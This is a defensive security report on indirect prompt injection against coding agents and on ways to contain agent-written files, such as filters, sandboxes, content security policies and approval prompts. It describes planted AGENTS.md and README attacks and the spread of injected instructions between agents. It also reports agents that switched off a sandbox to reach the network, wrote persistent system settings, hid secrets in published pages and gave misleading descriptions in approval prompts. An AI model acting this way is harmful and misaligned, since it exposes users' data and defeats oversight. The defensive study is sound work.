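CDR keeps a document's words because the reader needs them. Words cannot harm a PDF reader or a spreadsheet program, but an AI agent may act on them. In an indirect prompt injection, an AI model reads material that contains instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. A rebuilt file can therefore be harmless to every ordinary program and still make an agent install software or send out private data.

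### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

An agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any files into one sequence of text for the model to process. Markers in the sequence show where a user's message or a tool's result begins. Developers train models to give priority to the developer and the user, but no parser enforces this. Programmers once caused a similar problem in databases by pasting customers' names into commands. They solved it by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never interprets the name as part of the command. Language models can't use this solution because they have no separate channel for data.

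The same sentence can be an instruction or data, so a stricter format would not be enough to tell them apart. "Send the revised figures to the bank" is an instruction when a manager writes it to an agent, and data when it appears in a letter the agent has to summarise. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), which presents a filter called SONAR, starts from this problem. The defender cannot rely on markers or formatting to find a planted instruction, and does not know where in the text it might be.

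Planted instructions can look like ordinary working text. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes a test in which the security firm Tenet put a false bug report in Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. The report's "Resolution" section imitated Sentry's own advice and included a command. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent ran the command. Tenet reports an 85% success rate for the attack, which worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

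The Hacker News (2026) describes agents that ran a harmful program because a project's README, the file that introduces the project to new users, recommended a script as a security check. Anthropic had released three patches in six months for attacks through settings files, but they did not help because this attack came through the README.

An instruction can put an agent at risk even when no attacker wrote it. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports on researchers who collected 8,265 files that website owners had written for AI readers. Of these, 120 pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. A Fortune 500 company's machine did so within an hour, and a few dozen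 others followed. Coding agents, including Claude and Codex, had installed the packages. A filter for malicious instructions would probably have passed these files, because the website owners seem to have made honest mistakes.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents are designed to follow instructions in certain files. Developers keep a file named AGENTS.md in a project folder, with notes such as how to run the tests, and the agent reads it at the start and follows it. Anthropic's Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md. This is safe only if only the developers can put such a file in the folder.

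Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026) describes a case in which this condition failed. The company sells software that monitors AI agents, and the software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious JavaScript package before any code ran. Researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the attempt to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file had got there. It was 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. Its length and dull tone helped the attack, because agents refuse a short request to install the package.

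The Downloads folder mattered because a web page can save a file there without a click and can choose its name and contents. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but not for plain text. In tests reported in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such a file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked first. Forever Security demonstrated this route but does not know whether the attacker used it.

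The attack also needs someone to start an agent in that folder. Codex ignores an AGENTS.md file in an untrusted folder, but it will trust Downloads if the user has run it there before. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. Its customers are companies, so the share of employees who do this is probably lower. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that a file in Downloads can also affect work in its subfolders, because Claude Code reads instruction files from every folder above the one where it starts.

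Weizman and Samet tested the original file in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator; the researchers ran the real package once. Codex also changed computer-wide settings, so every later session would start the attacker's command even if the AGENTS.md file were deleted. Cornelißen adds that when the sandbox blocked network access, Codex started another process with the sandbox switched off.

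The researchers tested Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md they wrote themselves, which nobody has found on a customer's machine. The file contained instructions to change a setting so that the agent would send its requests, along with the user's login token, to the researchers' server. Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests, and in about a fifth of them the researchers could run code in the same session. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve such a change and often refuses to make it. The 90% and 50% rates come from different attacks, so they are a poor comparison of the two products, although Weizman and Samet did find Claude much harder to fool.

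### Whether there is anything to patch

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed, much like a browser that displays a phishing page. On this view, the fault lies in combining a folder that websites can write to with an agent that trusts it.

The firm has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because a company that cannot wait for a patch has more reason to buy monitoring. Cornelißen calls the firm's post partly an advertisement and notes that nobody has independently checked its figures.

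The argument is convincing about the model, which cannot tell from the words alone who wrote a file, but it seems too strong about the product around the model. Windows and macOS can mark downloaded files as coming from the internet, so a coding agent could ask the user before following an instruction file with that mark. It could also refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted folder. These changes would make this route much harder to use but would not help against a false bug report.

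*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, found no public response from either company as of 2 November. Both companies already advise people to start agents in a project's own folder, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*.

OpenAI did respond to an earlier case, in which NVIDIA showed that a compromised software library could write an AGENTS.md file that made Codex add a delay to a program and leave this out of its summary for the developer. According to daily.dev's summary of the research, OpenAI considered the risk not significantly greater than that of any compromised library. That is a fair answer for a library, which can already run code on the machine, but a web page normally cannot.

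### How instructions spread between agents

An injected instruction can affect agents beyond the first one that reads it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives the example of a compliance agent that accepts a planted instruction and passes a tainted approval to the agent coordinating the work. The approval looks like a normal decision to the coordinator. Models may also be more likely to follow injected instructions from other agents than from outside sources. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites work in which models that resisted an instruction from outside followed the same instruction when it came from another agent.

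*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how far one planted text can spread through ordinary shared files. The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, in which each person had an assistant with its own files and memory. The assistants could not contact each other and only read, wrote and edited documents at their users' request. One document contained the attacker's instructions. An assistant that accepted them saved them in its memory and reproduced them in later files, and the attacker's server restored any lost wording.

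| Model behind the assistants | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs in which the attack reached at least one assistant | Runs in which it passed through four assistants in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% |

A hop is one step of this spread, from the planted document to an assistant or from one assistant to the next. The study fits a simple model in which the attack continues from each hop to the next with the same probability p. If S(h) is the share of runs that reach hop h, then

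S(h) = S(1) × p^(h − 1)

After a correction for simulations that ended while the attack was still spreading, p was 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of surviving chains therefore halves about every two hops with Luna but falls by only about 2% per hop with DeepSeek.

The main limit on the spread was how often assistants came across infected files. Assistants that read one adopted the attacker's goal in 69% of cases with Luna and in every case with DeepSeek. In three larger simulations with 30 assistants each, the most prolific fifth of infected assistants caused 69% of the transmissions. One file caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run. A company could get much of the benefit of screening by starting with the most widely shared files. Wiping an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak, because the next infected file can restart it.

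The figures come from a setting that favoured the attacker. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, every assistant in a group used the same model, and the software screened neither memories nor outgoing connections. The server also helps the attack only if assistants can send files to unknown addresses. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report milder results in *Mind Viruses*. They put one agent with a contagious ideology into a team of six that shared a coding project. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted an ideology of AI supremacy that spread among agents running on three other models. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions gave nearly complete protection.

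The wording of the message often changed over longer chains of agents because each agent paraphrased it. In some chains the original ideology faded, but the agents kept passing something on. The payloads that lasted longest included instructions to copy the text exactly.

### Whether agents in a team check each other

A reviewer agent may be a weak safeguard, even if it reads everything the analyst agent sends. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents in teams often check less than an agent working alone. Their experiments involved no attacker, so they measure how carefully agents check in ordinary work.

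In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on this data, so the result shows which one the agents favoured. In one version a single agent did the work, and in the other a manager agent worked with eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another.

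Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix the cause. Teams did all of this less often. Each coder was responsible for one part, and agents that noticed a problem elsewhere often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Across the models, a single agent scored 0.241 higher than a team on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers allowed for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, the advantage fell to 0.039. The share of the gap that these behaviours account for is

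(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 ≈ 84%

The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where it held consistently for only one model.

Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and for one coder to become the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The study used only Claude models, so the remedy may work differently with others.

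For files, one component should be responsible for safety and have the power to refuse. Otherwise, a reviewer agent whose task is to confirm the sales figures may well see a strange instruction in the analyst's note, treat it as outside its task and forward the archive to the manager.

### Removing invisible characters

The simplest way to clean text for an agent is to delete characters that people cannot see. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that join or separate letters without taking up space, as well as invisible versions of the English letters. A sentence written in these letters is invisible on screen, but a language model may still receive and read it.

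A cleaner can delete invisible characters from an English sales report with almost no loss. Deleting them everywhere would damage other text, because Persian, several Indian scripts and some emoji need invisible joining characters. An allowlist for each language avoids most of this damage. Applying it before any other filter makes sense, since invisible characters inside a word can prevent a filter from recognising it.

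This step removes one place to hide instructions, but it has no effect on instructions written in ordinary readable text, such as those in the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder.

### Filters that delete instructions

Other filters try to find planted instructions and remove them while keeping the data. They differ mainly in how they recognise an instruction.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules and no language model. It removes text that imitates the markers at the start of a system's or user's turn. It also replaces text that addresses the agent about its task or dictates a tool call, and any claim that a payee's account has changed, including a genuine notice that a supplier has changed banks. If a sentence addresses the agent, SPILLWAY removes everything from there to the end of that tool's result, including any figures. One rule targets the template that a standard test collection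 uses for its planted instructions. SPILLWAY should therefore do well on that test, but an attacker has no reason to use the template.

Besides the filter, SPILLWAY relies on a separate check to decide whether the agent may act on a particular target. This check uses an index of the uncleaned typed values that tools returned. The filter is still useful because an agent that has read an injection may neglect the user's task even if it cannot complete a harmful action.

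*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) instead trains a language model, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, as a filter. Given the user's request and the data, the filter has to copy out the data without any planted instructions. Early versions sometimes deleted the instruction and then invented the rest of the document. The developers added training examples that end abruptly, so that the filter would learn to stop where the data stops, and placed the planted instructions at random positions. Invented text, such as a false sales figure, would be a serious fault in a report. An ordinary program can easily detect it by checking that every word of the output appears in the original in the same order, because a correct output only leaves things out.

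*PISanitizer* (2025) describes a filter that tells a model to follow any instructions in the text, which exposes a planted instruction, and then removes that instruction before the main model reads the text. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) uses a simpler test as one of its baselines. A model has to repeat a given word and ignore the text that follows. If it fails to repeat the word, the text probably contains an instruction that the model followed instead.

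All filters that use a model share a weakness with malware scanners. The filter and the agent process the same text separately, so an instruction that the filter's model misses may still work on the agent's model. The filter also has to process the attacker's text, so an injection can target the filter itself.

Removing more text reduces the risk but also loses more of the content. *VIGIL* (2026) includes a strict sanitiser for the descriptions that tools supply to agents. It keeps the basic statement of what a tool does and the list of its inputs and outputs, and deletes commands, recommendations, conditions and every sentence with words such as "must" or "should". This loss is reasonable for a tool description, but the same filter would delete the sentence in a maintenance manual giving the pressure that operators must not exceed, and most of the obligations in a contract.

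### What happens when attackers adapt

Attackers can revise their text to get past a filter, just as they can revise a file to get past CDR. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an AI agent wrote, tested and revised versions of an attack. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted most early versions, and the agent needed 4,002 test jobs to find one that met the researchers' standard. The researchers stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, the attack reached a second assistant in about 20% of runs, similar to the rate for Luna at a comparable stage. They conclude that a stronger model makes a successful attack more expensive but does not rule it out.

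They also tried an off-the-shelf classifier that checks text for instructions from anyone other than the user before an assistant saves it to memory. The classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack, and 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. With so few harmless examples, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 36%. The researchers had developed the attack against assistants without this classifier, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how well it would catch attacks designed to evade it. A determined attacker would include the classifier when searching for an attack that works.

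The warning that protected agents in the *Mind Viruses* experiments takes almost no effort to add and is worth including, but an attacker who expects it can also look for wording that works despite it.

### Passing on only fixed fields

The strongest defence is to send the receiving agent only schema-limited messages with no free-text fields, so an attacker has nowhere to write an instruction. If a model has to read a free-form document to fill in the fields, an instruction planted in the document can still mislead that model. Through the fields, though, it can only cause a wrong value of a permitted type, such as the wrong region or amount.

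| Method | What it removes | What a harmless file loses | What still reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting invisible characters | Text that people cannot see on the screen | Almost nothing, if the rules suit the language | Every visible instruction |
| Deleting instructions | Text that the filter recognises as a command to the agent | Some genuine advice, procedures and warnings | Commands that the filter misses, and false statements |
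| Passing on fixed fields | All free text | Explanations, caveats and anything the designers did not expect | Wrong values of a permitted type |

The table lists protections from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones lose more content. A company can choose a different protection for each recipient. An agent that can make payments should get only fields, while one that drafts a summary for a person to read, and has no access to tools or private data, can safely receive much more of the original text.

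In the sales archive, the analyst's Markdown note could become three fields containing the names of the script and its data file and the expected total. The reviewer agent could then rerun the calculation without reading the note. It would miss the analyst's remark that one region's figures are provisional, so that remark would have to go to the manager.

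## Isolating files that must stay executable

The Python script in the sales archive is useful only if it runs. The same is true of notebooks, interactive dashboards and build files, which are among the most common things agents produce. CDR would break these files, so the remaining defence is isolation, which limits what a file can reach while it runs. A dashboard, a workbook and a script each need different limits because different programs open them.

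### Web pages and SVG charts

Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. A script can read the data and logins stored for its own origin, but not for others. OpenCode's chat page was dangerous because a script in a model's reply had the same origin as the interface that accepted commands. A page written by an agent should therefore have a different origin from the application that displays it.

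The application can also display the page in an iframe, a frame that holds one web page inside another, with the frame's "sandbox" setting turned on. Under WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the official HTML standard, the browser then treats the framed page as having an origin that matches no other, and disables its scripts, forms and pop-ups. A developer can turn individual abilities back on, such as scripts for an interactive dashboard. An SVG chart that needs its scripts can go in the same kind of frame.

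A sandboxed frame does not stop a page from fetching a picture from an outside server, so the page also needs a content security policy. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* says that a policy prevents leaks only as well as its loosest rule. A policy that blocks everything by default but allows pictures from any address still lets a page put private data in a picture's address. A policy that blocks pictures, fonts and scripts but sets no default also leaks, because browsers make other kinds of request that it does not cover.

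A script in the page might try to remove the policy. *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?* (Willison, 2026) tested this in Chromium and Firefox with policies written into the framed page itself. The scripts could not remove or weaken the policy, even by replacing the whole document.

Anthropic's Artifacts feature lets Claude publish a web page it has written at a private address. Each page has its own origin, and its policy allows the page's code to connect only to that origin. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* reports a test in which a page tried to contact an outside server in five ways, and the browser blocked all five. Anthropic's documentation lists exceptions for fonts from Google and JavaScript libraries from five public hosts. A page can use a connected service such as a calendar only through the viewer's account and with the viewer's agreement, so it cannot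 use the author's access.

MCP uses a similar design for the interface pages that a server can now supply to a chat application. The pages run in a sandboxed frame, and Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* requires developers to declare every outside address the pages contact. AI Engineer (2026), in an account of a conference talk, explains why ChatGPT cannot insert such a page directly into its own page. Without a sandbox, the inserted page would share ChatGPT's origin. It would also inherit a policy that blocks any script without a code generated for that request, so its own scripts would not run.

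None of these measures checks the page's content. Pluto Security gave Claude a supplier's integration guide that contained instructions to copy private settings into the page. In 10 of 85 attempts, Claude copied fake passwords and keys from a local file into a script block that browsers never display, and published the page. The browser would have stopped the page from sending the secrets anywhere, and a new page is visible only to its owner. But if the owner had shared the page, any viewer could have found the secrets in its source.

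The protection also ends when somebody saves the page. Plannotator, a tool for annotating such pages, warns that an exported page is active content again and can contain scripts and network requests. Willison's result suggests that a gateway could partly remedy this by writing a strict policy into the top of each HTML report before delivery, so that the policy stays with the file.

### A frame that cancelled its own sandbox

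The HTML standard warns developers against letting a sandboxed frame both run scripts and keep its real origin when that origin is the application's own, because the framed page's script can then remove the sandbox setting and reload itself without restrictions.

Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations run on their own servers, made this mistake in its HTML file preview. According to *CVE-2026-70486 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, a script in a previewed file could read the viewer's login token and take over the account. If the viewer was an administrator, the attacker might also have been able to run code on the server. The attacker needed an account with access to a terminal server connected to Open WebUI, but an agent that writes files for several colleagues might well have such access. Version 0.11.0 fixed the flaw.

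The same combination appeared in at least three other parts of the product. Debian's *CVE-2026-45303* describes it in the view that displays HTML from a chat, which the developers fixed in version 0.6.5. NVD's *CVE-2026-26193 Detail* describes it in content embedded in replies, where Open WebUI ignored its own setting for controlling the shared origin. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87995* (2026) describes it in the preview of programs running on the terminal server. That record appeared on 9 September, five weeks after the one for the file preview.

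Each of these fixes corrected a separate view. Serving potentially hostile pages from a dedicated domain, as WHATWG recommends, would have limited the damage in every view. Even with the wrong frame settings, a hostile page would have had the file domain's origin, where there are no login tokens to steal. The separate domain also protects a user if an attacker persuades them to open the page directly, outside any frame.

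### Office files from the internet

Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to files from the internet, such as browser downloads and email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains how Office uses it. Until 2022, a user could run the macros in a marked file by clicking a button in a warning banner. Office for Windows now blocks them, and the new banner has no such button, so a user who needs the macros has to remove the mark in the file's properties.

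Office also opens files from the internet in Protected View, a read-only mode. It does the same when it finds a fault in a file's structure or when the file comes from an unsafe folder, according to Microsoft's *What is Protected View?*. Microsoft's *Protected View* advises users to enable editing only after deciding that a file is safe. Protected View is separate from macro blocking, so a manager who enables editing to change a figure does not also allow the file's macros to run.

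The mark records where a file came from and nothing about its contents. Files don't get the mark when OneDrive's sync program downloads them or when a user opens them from a SharePoint site in a desktop application. Drives with the older FAT32 format cannot store it, and some unpacking tools do not copy it from an archive to the extracted files. Office ignores the mark on files in folders that the company has designated as Trusted Locations.

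These gaps cover several ordinary ways for an agent to deliver a workbook. If the agent saves the file to a synced company folder or writes it directly to the manager's computer, Office will probably treat it as if the manager had made it. A company whose agents never need macros can avoid the problem by disabling macros for everybody.

### Trust prompts in code editors

Code editors and coding agents often ask whether the user trusts a project folder before they load settings that can start programs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. The company received reports of them between mid-2025 and January 2026.

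The simplest of the three flaws affected developers who copied somebody else's project to review a proposed change. The project could contain a settings file with a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point in its work. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook before displaying the question "Do you trust this folder?" Anthropic fixed all three flaws, and Claude Code now reads project settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

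A working folder-trust prompt helps a developer read a stranger's project without running it. It is much less useful for a project that an agent is helping to write, because the developer has to trust the folder before the agent adds its settings files.

### Filters for generated code

Some developers try to make generated code safe by checking it before it runs. The history of the Python library PandasAI shows why this is difficult. PandasAI uses a language model to turn plain-English questions about data into Python code, which it then runs. Its developers had restricted which modules the code could load, but the code ran in the same process as the application, with all the application's access.

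NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's security testers got past the restrictions. The approved libraries had loaded other modules, including some that could start programs. The generated code reached those modules through an approved library, without having to load them itself. It could also disguise the names it used so that a filter would not recognise them.

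The repairs took a long time. An outside researcher first reported a problem publicly in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released a fix for NVIDIA's demonstration that July, but in November NVIDIA showed that other ways around the filter remained. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025. *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), a note from the CERT Coordination Center, lists import restrictions, protections against manipulated prompts and allowlists among the measures that NVIDIA bypassed.

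The maintainers then added a choice of security levels, a check in which a language model judges whether the code is safe, and an optional sandbox that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA believes the model-based check can still be bypassed and considers the sandbox the only reliable boundary.

The case is strong evidence against relying on filters. Such failures are also to be expected in theory, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever perform a given action. A filter must therefore refuse some harmless programs or admit some harmful ones. The case is weaker evidence that sandboxes hold, since NVIDIA reports no attempt to break the new one. Anthropic's account of its own products better shows how sandboxes perform in use, and includes several failures.

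### Containers, virtual machines and network limits

Anthropic isolates agent-written code differently in each of its three main products, mainly because their users differ in how well they can judge what a command will do.

| Product | Where the code runs | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | In a temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer |
| Claude Code | On the user's computer, in a sandbox that the operating system enforces | Files for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default |
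| Claude Cowork | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares, but not the user's stored credentials |

Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can read commands, so they can approve exceptions to the sandbox. This is convenient, but persuasive instructions in a file or a careless click can let a command run outside it. Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic does not expect them to judge such commands, so Cowork always runs code inside a virtual machine. The agent program also ran there at first, but Anthropic moved it out because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start.

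A sandbox with no network access and no credentials protects users when other defences fail. In a company exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A filter for planted instructions had little to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Blocking the outgoing connection, or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, would have prevented the theft.

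Limits on network access are difficult to get right because an approved address can also receive stolen data. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own API, so its network filter allowed that address. An outside report showed that a file in the user's shared folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for the same API. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The filter didn't stop the upload because it checked only the destination. Superhuman's email assistant had the same weakness when it allowed pictures from a Google domain that also accepted form data.

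Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything a program can do there. It added a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the API only if they carry that session's own token. A company that lets a script contact a file-sharing service should similarly limit the script to the company's account.

Anthropic reports that the established parts of its sandboxes, including gVisor and the software that runs the virtual machines, have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network filter it had written itself. This is a vendor's account and covers only known failures, but Anthropic is unusually open about them. Willison, who often complains that sandboxes are too poorly documented to judge, praised the account for its detail.

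Isolation also hides activity from defenders. Companies that wanted to use Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which helps an investigation but is not live monitoring.

To run the Python script in the sales archive, the reviewer agent needs only a fresh container with the script, a read-only copy of the sales data, and limits on time and memory. The script adds up figures, so it doesn't need a network connection or credentials. If it uses outside libraries, a separate step can install approved versions before the data goes in, because installing a package can run code.

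The container's output needs the same checks as any other artifact. A hostile script could write an SVG chart with an embedded script, or print instructions aimed at the reviewer agent. A script that runs harmlessly in the container may still be unsafe elsewhere, because code can behave differently on another date or machine.

### Signatures and provenance records

A provenance record describes a file's origin, such as which agent wrote it, from which data and at whose request. Neither this record nor a digital signature shows what the file will do when it runs.

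Office runs a macro signed by a publisher the computer trusts, even if the file has the Mark of the Web. Microsoft warns that this trust extends to every macro validly signed with the same certificate and can affect programs other than Office. If a company gives its reporting agent such a certificate to avoid warnings, anyone who can steer the agent can produce macros that run on every company computer that trusts the certificate. The agent should therefore not hold the signing key. A person or a separate program can sign the workbook after testing it.

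Anthropic notes that checking signatures and pinning package versions reduces the risk from malicious code but does not catch instructions planted in text for an agent to follow. A GitHub connector can pass a thorough audit and still deliver a README that misleads the agent.

A provenance record is only as accurate as the software that fills it in. When Claude Code publishes a web page, the request includes a field that seems intended to record whether a person was involved. Pluto Security found that this field was always set to "interactive", even in a session that published 28 pages without asking anyone. Anthropic's viewer handles authorship more carefully, letting colleagues see the publisher's name and showing outsiders with a public link the label "Content is user-generated and unverified."

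Accurate records are still useful after a file has passed its checks. A gateway can sign the version of the script it tested, so that a manager's computer will run only that version. If a company later discovers that someone manipulated one of its agents, the records also help it find every file that agent produced.

### What a person can approve

A human reviewer can only judge what the screen shows, and for most executable formats the ordinary view omits the parts that matter most.

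| Item | What the reviewer ordinarily sees | What may escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Web page or SVG chart | The drawn page | Scripts, blocks that never appear and the addresses the page contacts |
| Workbook | The values in the cells | Formulas, hidden sheets and macros |
| Notebook | Text, code and saved results | Scripts inside the results, and results that the code did not produce |
| Python script | All of the script's own code | What the libraries it loads will do |
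| Settings or build file | All of the text | Which program will run a line, and when |
| Approval prompt | A command, or a description of the action | Anything the description leaves out |

Approval prompts are particularly unreliable when the agent writes the description. In Cowork, the user must approve a new page before Claude creates it. In one of Pluto Security's tests, Claude hid private settings in a page and described it in the prompt as a status page for core services, without mentioning the settings. The request label in Claude for Excel, "Add visualization", was similarly uninformative. A product should generate such descriptions from the file itself, for example by listing the outside addresses in it and the local files whose contents it includes.

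Even accurate prompts work badly in large numbers. Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests, and that they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls this decline in attention approval fatigue. The 93% figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful reader would have approved those too. A better measure would be how often people approve harmful requests, but Anthropic gives no figure for that. In the worst case, where refusals are unrelated to danger, users would refuse only about 7% of harmful requests.

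Adding the sandbox to Claude Code reduced approval prompts by 84%, because users no longer had to approve actions that the sandbox made harmless. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This is a reasonable way to supervise a single agent if the user knows what to look for, but it is much harder with several agents working at once.

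A second model can approve some actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

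In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted something the user said too broadly. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic recommends the classifier for people who would otherwise skip approvals, not as a replacement for careful review of important systems.

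Human review is probably most useful for the few actions that a sandbox would otherwise refuse. For instance, if the sales script needs current exchange rates, the manager can be asked to approve a connection to one named service. The request is short and the manager can judge it, unlike the contents of the script.
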